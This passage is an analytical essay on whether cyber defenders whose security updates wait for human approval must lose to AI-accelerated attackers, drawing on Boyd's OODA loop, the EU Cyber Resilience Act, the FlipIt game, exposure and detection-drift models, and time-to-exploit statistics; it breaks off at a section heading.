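# Adaptation tempo: must defenders whose updates wait for human approval lose to machine-speed attackers?

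## What is the argument that human-paced updates must lose?

Adaptation tempo is how fast one side in a contest completes lasting changes to its methods, compared with its opponent. In computer security, defenders adapt when they install a patch (a correction to faulty software), write a new detection rule or retrain a model that recognises attacks. Attackers adapt when they learn of a weakness and build a way to use it. In many organisations, a named person must approve a change to a defence before it takes effect. Some security executives and researchers now consider this step untenable. Attackers who use AI act at machine speed, meaning faster than any person could approve step by step, and on this view a defence that waits for people will lose to them. In the strongest version of this argument, machines should decide how the defence changes.

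Kevin Mandia, who founded the incident-response firm Mandiant and now the AI security company Armadin, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "You can't have a human in the loop" or the defence will be too slow (quoted in Berrey, *Speed Is a Trap*, 2025). Berrey thinks this advice leads to corporate catastrophe, though he grants that no person can sort a thousand alerts in a millisecond. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports that Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, agrees with Mandia, and that Vodafone's security chief, Emma Smith, doubts that a person in the loop can last for operations at scale. *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, extends the claim from stopping intrusions to repairing flaws, arguing that human teams cannot absorb the work if an AI agent finds a thousand flaws in an hour. Mandia,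 deSouza and Palo Alto Networks may be right, but they all sell automated defences, which is a reason to look for a source that sets out the argument in full.

A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes this argument in a 2026 opinion essay. It starts from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military description of how a fighter makes decisions. AI tools can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but as long as a person does the deciding, the whole cycle runs at that person's pace. An opponent who has taken people out of the cycle doesn't have that limit. The contributor applies this to software repair, where the attacker's AI might find a flaw and weaponise it in minutes while the defender's AI sends its proposed fix to a person for review. The contributor calls that review "the step that ensures we lose" in some settings.

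The same essay also objects to human review for a reason that has little to do with speed. Reviewers must either redo the machine's work, which loses most of the benefit of having the machine, or approve work they haven't checked. The essay's example is a Microsoft programme in which US-based "digital escorts" formally entered code changes for engineers in China to satisfy Pentagon rules, often without understanding the changes. An organisation in that position is slowed by review without becoming safer. It should either make the review genuine, by slowing the system or narrowing its scope, or admit that the machine is making the decisions and build controls suited to that.

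These complaints have different implications. Dropping an empty review doesn't reduce safety, even if attackers are slow. But the contributor says that review sometimes catches real errors. Dropping it in those cases would reduce safety, and the attacker's speed alone isn't enough to justify that. The contributor denies making a blanket case for autonomy and would treat reversible actions differently from irreversible ones.

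In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) writes, "Static, human-paced security is finished", and argues that its replacement must be continuous and operated by AI agents. He bases this argument on the sequence by which a software flaw turns into an attack.

### From flaw to fix

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its owner never intended. It may go unnoticed for decades until a researcher, a criminal, an intelligence service or an AI system finds it. Someone who finds the flaw and wants it fixed usually tells the software's maker privately, and the maker writes a patch. Disclosure is when the flaw becomes public. The flaw normally gets a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws, and ideally the patch is ready the same day.

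Defenders then begin installing the patch, while attackers study both the announcement and the patch, which reveals the flaw it fixes. They want to build an exploit, a program or method that uses the flaw to break in. The time-to-exploit is the time from disclosure to the first known use in an attack, although some datasets start counting from the patch. It is negative if the attack came first. A zero-day is a flaw that someone attacked before it was disclosed or before a fix existed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the firm VulnCheck each keep a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), flaws that attackers have used in practice.

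Finding a flaw and building a usable exploit for it are separate steps. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, said in March 2026 that AI had sped up discovery enormously (CyberScoop, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be ‘insane’*, 2026). He had not yet seen the same speedup for exploits that get past the protections on modern processors, and thought that might take another six months or a year.

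A defender's update cycle is the path from learning of a threat to running the changed defence, and its steps are detect, build, test, approve, install and verify. Human approval is one of those six steps. A team that retrains a detection model follows much the same cycle, with training in place of programming.

### Two clocks

Much of the debate fails to distinguish the minutes defenders have to stop an intrusion already under way (the response clock) from the days or weeks they need to change the defence itself (the update clock).

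The most alarming figures are usually about the response clock. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Mandiant's finding that the median time between an attacker's first access and the hand-off to the next stage of the attack had fallen from eight hours to 22 seconds, which is too short to convene a meeting. SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to break out from the first machine to others. Mandia was talking about this clock when he told CyberScoop that a company under attack won't have time to call in outside experts and sign a contract, and will need systems that quarantine odd behaviour at once.

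But quarantining a machine under existing rules isn't adaptation. A person can approve a rule in March, and a computer can apply it in under a second in July. Drexler, discussed below, makes the same point about nuclear strategy, which planners revise over years but which provides for an immediate counterstrike.

The speed of a defender's response is easily confused with the speed of its updates. SecureWorld's article describes a ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent. After a login attempt failed, the agent took 31 seconds to find another way in. The article concludes that the agent adapted faster than most security teams can open a ticket, which is true in the everyday sense of "adapted". But the defender needed a fast response in those 31 seconds, and no patch or retrained model could have arrived in time, even without human approval.

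Stamos's prediction of "Patch Tuesday, exploit Wednesday" is about the update clock. Patch Tuesday is the day each month when Microsoft releases its fixes. Only sophisticated attackers could once work backwards from those fixes to an exploit, but he expects AI to let everyone else do it too. Fast quarantine may limit the damage, but the flaw stays open until the update is installed.

The Information Security Forum, an industry body that opposes letting AI take charge of cyber defence, accepts automated containment in the first seconds of an attack. It also wants a person watching whenever an AI whose conclusions nobody can trace makes changes to live systems. These positions are consistent because containing an attack and updating a defence run on different clocks. The 22-second figure doesn't undermine them, since only evidence about the update clock can show that changes to a defence should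 go ahead without approval.

### A law that assumes a winnable race

Mayoral-Vilches uses the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets mandatory security requirements for products with digital elements, to make his argument about update speed. Manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting since September 2026, and most of their other duties begin in December 2027. They must assess risks, handle flaws throughout a support period and remediate them "without delay", but the Act doesn't require flawless software. A product undergoes a conformity assessment when it reaches the market, and again only after a substantial modification.

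The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. It is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions, and actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has done so. Only active exploitation triggers the duty to report, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days.

Mayoral-Vilches finds four unstated assumptions in this design: that discovering flaws takes scarce human skill, that a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale, that exploitation is rare enough to notice, and that fixes keep pace with discovery. He thinks the law can cope with a glut of discovered flaws, since manufacturers can prioritise and document their reasons, but not once fixes fall behind. A duty to patch protects customers only while *W*, the time from disclosure to attack, is longer than *U*, the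 length of the update cycle. By his account, *W* has collapsed (the median in the data he relies on reached zero in 2025), and a more diligent manufacturer can't lengthen it because the attacker sets it.

The inequality is sound, but it concerns the length of the whole update cycle, not human approval in particular. If the steps run one after another and approval takes time *A*, removing approval shortens the cycle from *U* to *U* − *A*. This changes the result only when *W* falls between *U* − *A* and *U*. In a hypothetical 20-day cycle with two days for approval, an attack on day 19 would succeed only if approval were required, while an attack on day 5 would succeed either way. If the attack comes before disclosure, *W* is negative and no update that starts at disclosure can arrive in time, whether or not people are involved.

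Mayoral-Vilches also wants humans to supervise the machines, and he prefers the word "automated" to "autonomous". His version of continuous defence uses agents that keep testing a product against current attack methods and feed in fixes at machine speed. His evidence includes trials on two robots, with agents from the family his own company, Alias Robotics, develops. He also published six predictions running to 2028, each with a result that would refute it. Most concern institutions, for example whether anyone will challenge the 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines as too slow. One concerns benchmark scores for AI exploitation of real flaws. None measures how often an attack arrives before the fix, so all six could come true without settling whether human-paced updates must lose.

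### Why the question bears on AI design

The dispute also bears on a proposal about how to build advanced AI. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a collection of AI services can provide general AI capabilities. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translation, and doesn't rewrite itself while doing so. A separate development process pools experience from many deployed copies, builds a better version, tests it and releases it as an upgrade. Developers can put far more data and computing into this process than any single copy could use, and they can test a stable product thoroughly before release. Since this process can also produce new services on request, Drexler concluded that agents which modify themselves would add no compelling value, and that people have little reason to accept their risks.

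Fast opponents are a hard case for Drexler's view. A malware detector is a bounded service that doesn't change between upgrades, while attackers keep changing their methods. If they change more in a day than developers can respond to in a week, a detector that modifies itself would have the value Drexler denies. He grants that speed favours AI control of tactical actions, such as launching defensive missiles, but holds that strategic decisions leave people time to choose among options that AI suggests. Changing a defence fits neither description well. He also argues that people can slow a development loop by participating in it, but need not slow it by guiding and monitoring it from outside. However, he makes that argument for basic AI research, and expects many applications that act on the world to need extensive human involvement. A security update is an application of that kind. Still,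 a separate development process could be fully automated and issue a new detector every hour, and the detector would remain a bounded service. So even if defenders couldn't wait for human approval, that alone wouldn't make the case for self-modifying agents.

### The five premises

The full argument from fast attackers to autonomous defences needs all five of its premises. For example, someone who accepts that attackers are fast and updates are slow, but thinks testing causes the delay, will want faster tests and can keep human approval.

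1. Attackers adapt in hours. Dated records of first attacks would confirm this if they showed it for a large share of the flaws that defenders have to fix, counting from the same event each time. The publication of an exploit isn't enough, since many exploits may never hit anyone. The premise would fail if the quick attacks turned out to be a small and unusual group. It would also be in trouble if the short averages came mainly from zero-days, because an attacker who knew of the flaw beforehand wasn't adapting to the news of it.

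2. Defenders' updates take far longer. The evidence has to cover the whole update cycle, on machines that attackers can reach. There is a trap in the comparison: time-to-exploit records the first known attack anywhere in the world, while patching statistics usually describe a typical organisation. A fair test would set a defender's update cycle against the time until attackers reach that same defender. The premise would fail if exposed systems mostly received their fixes within hours and the long averages came from machines that no attacker can get at.

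3. The slower side loses. "Loses" could mean a single break-in or it could mean serious harm, and the premise is much easier to defend for break-ins. Confirmation would be a finding that, among organisations with similar systems, slow updaters suffer more serious breaches, and increasingly so as attackers speed up. Slow updaters who come to little harm, because other protections hold, would count against it. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, expects the latter. Writing as MalwareTech (2026), in *Machine Speed is a lie*, he points out that attacks have spread by themselves since 1988 and holds that the defences which stop the fastest of them need no AI. His history is mostly about the response clock, since a worm can spread quickly without its makers adapting quickly. Stamos comes closer to the premise itself. He believes defenders can't patch their way out, and would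 have them make it hard for intruders to move around or stay once inside. If that works, a defender can lose the patching race and still avoid the worst of the damage.

4. Human approval causes the delay. Time stamps from real update cycles could settle this. If finished and tested fixes spend most of the cycle waiting for a signature, the premise holds. If the time goes into building the fix, testing it or finding the affected machines, it fails. Two remarks from people who stress the attackers' speed point towards failure. The Cipher Brief contributor concedes that review doesn't take much time by human standards, which hardly accounts for weeks. Stamos told CyberScoop that AI developers are sitting on thousands of bugs that they lack the capacity to verify or patch. Those bugs are waiting for somebody to do the work, and abolishing sign-off wouldn't move them.

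5. Nothing short of autonomous adaptation removes the delay. Autonomous adaptation means that a system decides for itself what to change in a defence and puts the change into effect without human approval. Because the premise says "nothing", one working arrangement in which people still decide what changes, and the fix arrives in time, would refute it. Candidates include approving whole classes of change in advance and the supervised agents that Mayoral-Vilches proposes. To confirm the premise, someone would have to show that the best of these arrangements still lose, and that autonomous adaptation does better even after counting the damage from its own bad changes. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, agree that defenders can no longer take time to patch for granted. They imagine organisations whose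 AI agents find and repair flaws in running software without waiting for the vendor. They call this speculation, and they leave open whether such patches would be correct and who would be liable for a bad one.

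## Does the side that adapts faster win?

The Cipher Brief contributor's case against human review starts from the OODA loop, as do many sales pitches for automated defence. John Boyd, the American fighter pilot who devised the loop, came close to saying that the faster side wins, but he also said a lot that counts against that claim. His work offers no way to estimate how much safer a security team would be if it patched in five days instead of twenty, so simple arithmetic is more useful for that question.

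### Boyd's own version

Boyd published almost nothing. After retiring from the US Air Force in 1975, he gave briefings, some hours long, and kept rewriting the slides for years. Grant Hammond, who taught at the Air War College, edited a 1987 version of the slides, published in 2018 as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*.

The argument begins with dogfights, for which Boyd wanted a fighter that could lose and regain energy faster than its opponent while turning more tightly. A pilot in such a plane can make a pursuer overshoot, or can stay inside the turn of an opponent trying to escape. Boyd called these abrupt changes "fast transients" and concluded from them that, to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

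Getting inside an opponent's loop means, roughly, changing the situation before he can respond to it. Suppose one pilot breaks left. The other sees the turn, works out what it means and begins a counter-move, but by then the first has reversed and the counter-move no longer fits. After a few rounds, the second pilot is responding to things that are already over, and his picture of the fight is out of date. Boyd wanted to create this mismatch so that the opponent would overreact, underreact and finally fall into disorder. One way to create it was to act quickly. Another was to hide or mislead, so that the opponent took longer to understand events. Boyd described the combination as compressing your own time and stretching out the adversary's.

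People who say that the faster side wins can quote Boyd in support. Slightly East of New (2017), a website on his ideas, reproduces one of his slides: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." Coping with rapid change is close to, though not quite the same as, deciding quickly.

In his other slides, speed is only one of several conditions. A side should run through its loop "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". He warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to chaos on one's own side. An organisation that pushes out changes faster than its parts can coordinate would be an example. He also warned that harmony without rapidity makes a side rigid and predictable.

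### The importance of orientation

Boyd used "orientation" to mean the images and impressions through which people make sense of the world, which come from heritage, culture, experience and the events in front of them. He called it the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. A security team that believes intruders always bring malicious software with them will watch for that software and may miss someone who logs in with a stolen password, even if the team halves the time it takes to handle each malware alert.

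The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) draws on scientific method, treating a decision as a hypothesis and an action as its test. If the information or orientation is faulty, faster processing may only lead to the wrong action sooner. JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for the study of air power, has published similar doubts about using AI to speed up the loop and about treating speed as the main measure of performance. Human approval delays an update, but a reviewer who notices that the update solves the wrong problem has improved the defender's orientation.

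Boyd's admirers sometimes defend the claim that the quicker side wins by changing what "quick" means. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* gives an example, based on the Allied deception before D-Day, in which the deceiver has slower loops but keeps the initiative because it can follow its opponent's thinking and the opponent can't follow the deceiver's. On this account, Boyd would say that the deceiver had the quicker loop because it controlled the pace of events. That may be faithful to Boyd, but if the quicker side is by definition the side in control, then "the quicker side wins" can't be false, and it doesn't help decide whether an update should take an hour or a week.

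The familiar diagram of the loop, four arrows in a circle, is misleading, and Hammond notes that Boyd never drew it. Boyd's 1995 sketch has feedback running in several directions, along with channels of "implicit guidance and control" through which orientation can direct action without a separate, explicit decision. A trained pilot, for example, doesn't stop to choose each movement of the stick. In Boyd's version, much of the action doesn't wait for a person at the "decide" step, because people settled long before what to do in such cases, whereas the Cipher Brief argument requires every action to wait for that person.

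Jim Storr, a British officer, raised a related objection using the example of army divisions. A division takes about 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one, so its OODA loop should last at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr attributed this to armies observing, orienting and acting continuously but deciding only now and then. He concluded that there is no OODA loop. That seems too strong, but he is right that the durations of the steps don't simply add up when people work on several things at once.

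Boyd's remedy for slow decisions kept people involved. He wanted commanders to set aims centrally and let subordinates act at once within them, relying on trust and shared experience. When American command systems failed in the 1970s, he complained that the institutional response was more sensors, computers and communications, and he offered "the implicit nature of human beings" as the alternative. He was writing about machines that couldn't decide anything, so it would be unfair to cite him against AI agents, though citing him in their favour is at least as odd.

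### Simplification or fair summary?

TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) collects passages from a book on Boyd's theory by Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote his doctorate on Boyd. Osinga writes that the idea of cycling through the loop faster than an opponent is "not incorrect", and that Boyd often suggested it. But Osinga thinks it misses most of the theory, which concerns how organisms and organisations learn under uncertainty and how to stop an opponent from learning. Someone who reacts very fast but is surprised every time has learned nothing from their earlier reactions. Osinga adds that relative tempo and variety of rhythm matter more than absolute speed.

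Richard Bejtlich, who runs the TaoSecurity blog, assembled these passages because security vendors were already citing Boyd to sell speed in 2015. Similar claims still appear. *Like in an aerial dogfight*, from the Italian business school SDA Bocconi, attributes to Boyd the belief that whoever completes the loop fastest wins, and applies this to companies facing AI-equipped attackers. INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, had already called "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an over-simplification.

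Boyd is partly to blame, because he left slides rather than a book. The military affairs site Defense and the National Interest points out in a review of Osinga's work that a commentary on the slides may be incomprehensible to readers who don't have them. Because Boyd wrote so little down, others have been free to fill in the rest. In *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), Ian Brown complains that he kept finding confident statements about what Boyd said with little or nothing in the footnotes to support them. For this reason, the book prints transcripts of Boyd's lectures. Hammond's foreword says that many people misrepresent the loop as a way to win by speeding up, when Boyd never held that this was the only way to succeed.

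"Faster wins" is part of Boyd's argument, but it leaves out his conditions. His fuller claim is roughly that a side has a large advantage if it acts faster than its opponent can understand while still understanding events itself. Whether even this is true is a separate question.

Boyd offered thin evidence for this claim. His slides list three cases: the American F-86 fighter against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in Korea, the German defeat of France in 1940, and the Israeli raid on Entebbe airport in 1976. They don't give the length of either side's loop in any of these cases. Hammond puts the American kill ratio against MiGs at 10 to 1 in Korea and closer to 1 to 1 in Vietnam. The Korean figure fits Boyd's explanation, but a kill ratio depends on training, tactics and weapons as well as on how fast a plane can change direction. Hammond mentions, for example, that American missiles did much worse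 in Vietnam than their makers had claimed.

In *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, Greenwood and Hoffman, two retired Marine officers who admire John Boyd, concede some of the criticisms of his work. They accept that he wasn't a professional historian and that his choice of cases showed some bias, though they dismiss as hyperbole one critic's charge that his reading of history was fraudulent. They report that other scholars have found it hard to apply his cockpit experience to whole campaigns. They think that strategy depends less on fast decisions than on identifying the right problem, and that the time-pressed loop needs some adapting for staff officers who plan in peacetime. Repairing a flaw in software that thousands of companies use seems to fall between air combat and peacetime planning, because it is urgent but takes more planning and testing than a dogfight does.

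Boyd's argument also fits patching poorly. In his account, the faster side wins by confusing the slower one, but in a patching race the defender usually isn't confused. The software's maker has published the fix and the security team knows what it does, but nobody has installed it yet. An attacker who arrives first gets in because the hole is still open, however well the defender understands the situation. Detection is closer to what Boyd described, because attackers change their methods until their attacks no longer look like what the defender expects. The value of speed may differ between patching and detection, and it can be estimated for each.

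### How long the hole stays open

Patching allows the simplest calculation. With both times counted from disclosure,

*days exposed = max(0, time to fix − time to exploit)*

The "max" keeps exposure from falling below zero, so there are no exposed days if the fix goes in before the first attack. In the earlier example of a 20-day update cycle that includes two days for approval, a first attack on day 5 leaves the system exposed for 15 days, or 13 without the approval step. Mayoral-Vilches compares the time to attack with the length of the update cycle, which shows only whether the attack or the fix comes first. Here the attack comes first with or without approval. But each day saved after attacks begin still leaves one day less for them to succeed, a smaller benefit that the exposure formula includes and his comparison misses.

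Suppose instead that attackers began using the flaw ten days before anyone disclosed it. The time to exploit is now −10, and the 20-day cycle leaves 30 days of exposure. Faster patching is still well worth having because it can remove up to 20 of those days, but even a defender who installed the fix at the instant of disclosure would have been exposed for ten. Avoiding those ten days requires finding the flaw before the attackers do, or having some other protection that works without the patch.

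The risk added by each day of exposure depends on how many attackers are active. If an unpatched system has a 1% chance of a break-in each day, the chance is about 14% over 15 days and 12% over 13, so two days of waiting for approval add roughly two percentage points. If automated tools are sweeping the internet and the daily chance is 50%, a break-in is nearly certain over either period. The defender would have to cut the exposure to a single day just to have an even chance of escaping. Saving two days therefore helps modestly when attacks are occasional and hardly at all when they are constant, unless the rest of the cycle shrinks too.

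This could support either side of the argument about autonomy. Under heavy attack, the total delay must be kept to hours, so opponents of approval can correctly argue that two days of it is too long. But a week of testing or a wait for a monthly maintenance window is also too long, and measured patching times include plenty of both. Removing approval from a long cycle and leaving the rest alone is the one option that does little good whether attacks are heavy or light.

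The formula tends to overstate how long any one defender was in danger, because time-to-exploit is a worldwide figure. It also covers only the time until the fix is installed, although an intruder who entered before then may still be inside.

It also treats each flaw as though a team had nothing else to do. SDA Bocconi gives the example of an organisation where AI finds a thousand flaws a week and staff can close a hundred. The backlog grows by 900 a week and reaches 9,000 after ten weeks. If staff work through it in order, a flaw found then will wait another 90 weeks. Instant approval would not shorten that wait, because the organisation lacks the people and machinery to do repairs faster, but choosing which flaws to fix first would help a great deal. SDA Bocconi also suggests that a company which finds a hundred flaws and fixes them all may be safer than one which finds ten thousand and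 fixes half. That is doubtful, at least if the software is similar, since an attacker can still find the flaws the first company never looked for.

### A game of repeated takeover

The race over a single flaw ends, but attackers come back, and a defender who wins one race will soon face another. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analysed this kind of repeated contest as a game. The paper was written by the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest and three researchers at RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company that had itself suffered a serious breach.

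Two players, an attacker and a defender, compete to control a password, a computer or a whole network. Each has a button that always gives them control but carries a penalty each time they press it. Neither player can see when the other presses, so a defender may wrongly believe for weeks that the system is clean. A player's score is the share of time they are in control, minus the average penalty for their presses.

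In the simplest version both sides move at regular intervals, with the starting points chosen at random. Say the attacker moves once a day and the defender once every 30 days. Each time the defender takes control, the attacker's next move is somewhere between zero and 24 hours away, or half a day on average. The defender therefore holds the system for half a day in every 30, which is one sixtieth of the time, or about 1.7%. In general,

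*slower side's share = ½ × (slower side's move rate ÷ faster side's move rate)*

Modest improvements barely help this defender. Moving every 23 days instead of every 30, as might happen if approval took a week less, raises the share to 2.2%. Moving daily raises it to 50%, and moving hourly to about 98%. If real security worked this way, the claim that human-paced defenders must lose would be nearly proved, and speeding up would be of little use unless the defender came close to matching the attacker's speed.

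The result depends on the rule that every press of the button takes control, for as long as the game lasts. The defender can throw the attacker out but can never make it harder to return. This describes a stolen password reasonably well, because changing the password ends the attacker's access, but whoever stole the old one can try to steal the new one the same way. *FlipThem*, a later extension of the game to several resources, recommends the basic version for passwords and cryptographic keys. The rule describes a patch poorly, because a patch is supposed to close a particular way in and keep it closed.

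Suppose instead that the system has twelve routes in, each monthly update permanently closes one, and nobody opens new ones. The daily attacker still dominates the first year. After the twelfth update no routes remain, and the defender keeps control from then on, despite having adapted at one thirtieth of the attacker's pace. Over a long enough period, the defender's share approaches 100%. Real systems are unlikely to reach this point because new software brings new flaws, but some defences do close routes permanently, and these can let a slow defender win.

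A more realistic version lies between the two. Suppose that each fix closes a route and the attacker must then find another. If the search takes 60 days, and the defender needs 30 days from the next break-in to close the new route, the defender holds the system for 60 days out of every 90, or about 67% of the time. If AI cuts the search to one day, the defender's share falls to one day in 31, or about 3%. The share depends on how fast the attacker finds new ways in, not on how fast an attack runs once the attacker has one. Taking two days of approval out of the defender's 30 would raise the shares only to 68% and 3.4%.

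The original game does give a defender some reasons to be quick, and they depend on the cost of each move. Van Dijk and colleagues found that at equilibrium, when each player's rate is the best reply to the other's, the ratio of the two rates is the inverse of the ratio of costs. In one of their examples, a move costs the defender 1 unit and the attacker 1.5. The defender then moves every 3 units of time and the attacker every 4.5, and the defender holds the resource two thirds of the time. A defender whose moves cost 30 times as much as the attacker's does best by moving a thirtieth as often, and ends up with the same 1.7% as before. If this defender were forced to move faster, the extra moves would cost more than the extra control was worth. The remedy is to lower the cost of each move. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest using virtual machines, which are software copies of a computer that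 a company can easily wipe and rebuild from a clean original.

A defender can also move often enough that a rational attacker drops out of the game. If the defender moves at fixed intervals, an attacker who breaks in at a random moment between two moves keeps control for half an interval on average. The attacker gives up when that control is worth less than the cost of breaking in. If breaking in costs as much as ten days of control are worth, the defender only has to move more often than every 20 days, which doesn't require machine speed. But if AI makes the attack a hundred times cheaper, the threshold falls to just under five hours, which hurts a slow defender even if the attack is no faster.

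Moving on a fixed schedule makes a defender vulnerable to attackers who can tell when the defender last moved, for example because a stolen password stops working. Such an attacker can wait for each move and strike right afterwards. If both sides move once every 30 days and the attacker always follows one day behind, the attacker is in control for 29 days out of 30 without being any faster. Van Dijk and colleagues found that a defender can prevent this by moving at suitably random intervals, against which the attacker can do no better than move at a steady rate. This gives some support to Boyd's advice to act more irregularly.

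The choice of move can matter as well. Van Dijk and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker uses either a published exploit or a more resource-intensive zero-day, and the defender either patches a machine or uses more resources to reinstall its software. Reinstalling wins the machine back from an attacker who used a zero-day, but patching doesn't, however often the defender does it.

FlipIt is also limited in what it can show about human approval, because it counts how often a side moves, while approval mainly affects how long each change takes to come through. A company might release a security change every day even though each one spent a week with a reviewer. That company moves daily in FlipIt, but each of its fixes arrives a week late in the exposure formula. Approval reduces the rate of changes only if reviewers can't keep up with them, and in that case hiring more reviewers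 would help.

### Keeping up with a moving threat

A security hole is either open or patched, but a detection model loses accuracy gradually as attackers change their methods, and retraining improves it again. A delay for approval therefore leaves the model somewhat less accurate, by an amount that depends on drift, the rate at which the threat moves away from what the model learned.

A toy version makes the trade-off visible. Suppose that a detector has to estimate one number that distinguishes attacks from ordinary activity, and that the number moves steadily by *d* each day. The detector takes the average of everything seen over a training window of *T* days. Each day brings *n* samples, and each sample is off by a typical amount *s*, the noise. Approval then holds up the new version for *L* days. The error is roughly

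*d(T/2 + L) + s/√(nT)*

The first part is staleness. Data from a window of *T* days are on average *T*/2 days old, and they age another *L* days while the new version waits for approval. The second part is the uncertainty of an average, which shrinks with more samples. A longer window therefore makes the estimate more precise but more out of date. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window length, *T* = (*s*/(*d*√*n*))^(2/3). The lag *L* doesn't appear in this formula, so a defender with slow approval can't compensate for the delay by choosing a different window.

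The table below shows the results at three rates of drift, with *s* = 1 and *n* = 100. The last column uses 0.2, an arbitrary choice, as the highest error at which the detector is still useful.

| Drift per day | Best window | Error with no lag | Error with a 7-day lag | Longest lag that keeps the error within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 days | 0.07 | 0.14 | 13 days |
| 0.1 | 1 day | 0.15 | 0.85 | 12 hours |
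| 1 | 5 hours | 0.32 | 7.3 | none |

Whether a week's wait for approval is tolerable depends on how fast the threat drifts. At the slowest drift, the wait adds 0.07 to the detector's error, which doubles it but leaves the detector useful. At ten times that drift, the wait adds 0.7, which raises the error almost sixfold and makes the detector worthless.

The middle row doesn't require autonomy, however. Twelve hours is too short for a weekly committee but long enough for an on-call engineer to review test results and approve or reject the update. In the bottom row, the threat changes so fast that the detector fails even with no lag, so removing the human gains nothing. Autonomous retraining would be necessary only in a band between these rows, where the detector works if it updates within minutes but fails if it has to wait for a person. Such a band exists for any choice of numbers. Whether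 many real threats fall into it depends on how quickly detection models decay in practice, which can't be determined from the toy model.

With a hundred times as much data (10,000 samples a day) at the slowest drift, the detector's best window shortens to a day and its error without lag falls from 0.07 to 0.015. A seven-day lag still adds 0.07, bringing the error to 0.085. The detector is more accurate than before, but most of its remaining error now comes from waiting. Organisations with excellent data therefore have the most to gain, proportionally, from quick approval, and they may notice the effect of delay more than organisations whose detectors were never very accurate.

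Approval is only one source of staleness. The formula describes the detector on the day a new version goes live, but the detector keeps aging until the next version replaces it. If a team retrains every 30 days, its model is on average 15 days older than the formula gives. With two days for approval, the average delay is 17 days. Abolishing approval would cut this to 15 days, while keeping approval and retraining weekly would cut it to five and a half.

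This example is only an illustration, with numbers picked for convenience. Real threats don't drift at a constant rate in one direction. They may stay the same for months and then change suddenly, after which the old data mislead the defender until enough new examples arrive. The drift may also depend on the defender. Attackers who are getting through have little reason to change, so a defender who updates more often may provoke them to change more often too, which would erase some of the expected gain.

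The model also assumes that the detector measures the right thing. If attackers switch to a method that doesn't affect the number it tracks, neither fresher data nor a shorter lag can reduce the resulting error. This is the failure Osinga described, in which someone reacts quickly and is surprised every time. The team would have to notice that it was tracking the wrong signs and build a detector for others, which takes as long as someone, or some system, needs to work out what the attackers are now doing.

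## How fast are disclosed flaws attacked, and how sound are the figures?

Calculating how long a defender is exposed requires a time-to-exploit, and published figures for 2025 range from minus seven days to 120 days. Much of that spread arises because the compilers count different things.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's Mandiant, has the lowest figure, an estimated mean of −7 days, or a week before the patch is released. The *Methodology* of the Zero Day Clock, a public website built to show that defenders are running out of time, gives a median of zero. The security firm Rapid7 (2026) measured a median of 5 days from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, puts the average at 44 days. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) has the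 highest figure, a median of 120 days.

| Series | Counts from | Counts to | Statistic | 2025 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First known attack | Mean | −7 days | 63 days (2018–19) |
| Zero Day Clock | Publication in the US vulnerability database | Earliest dated record of exploitation | Median | 0 days | 771 days (2018) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Median | 5 days | 8.5 days (2024) |
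| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First use in attacks | Average | 44 days | 745 days (2020) |
| VulnCheck | Publication in the CVE list | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median | 120 days | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

Counting from disclosure instead of from the patch can change the sign of the figure. Fortinet silently patched a flaw in its VPN software on 28 November 2022 and disclosed it on 12 December, according to TechTarget. An attack on 5 December would have been recorded as +7 in a dataset that counts from the patch and −7 in one that counts from disclosure. Most patches come out closer to disclosure than that. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), in *Think Fast*, studied 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 for Mandiant and found that the patch arrived nine days after disclosure on average, though in 59% of cases it came the same day. If the nine-day gap still held in 2025, Mandiant's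 −7 would become +2 when counted from disclosure.

Rapid7's interval ends when CISA lists the flaw, which may be well after the first attack. A zero-day that CISA lists three days after publication counts as plus three days. The median would also fall if CISA simply listed flaws faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) also reports that Rapid7's mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. A mean almost six times the median implies that a minority of flaws are listed very late.

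### What moves Mandiant's mean

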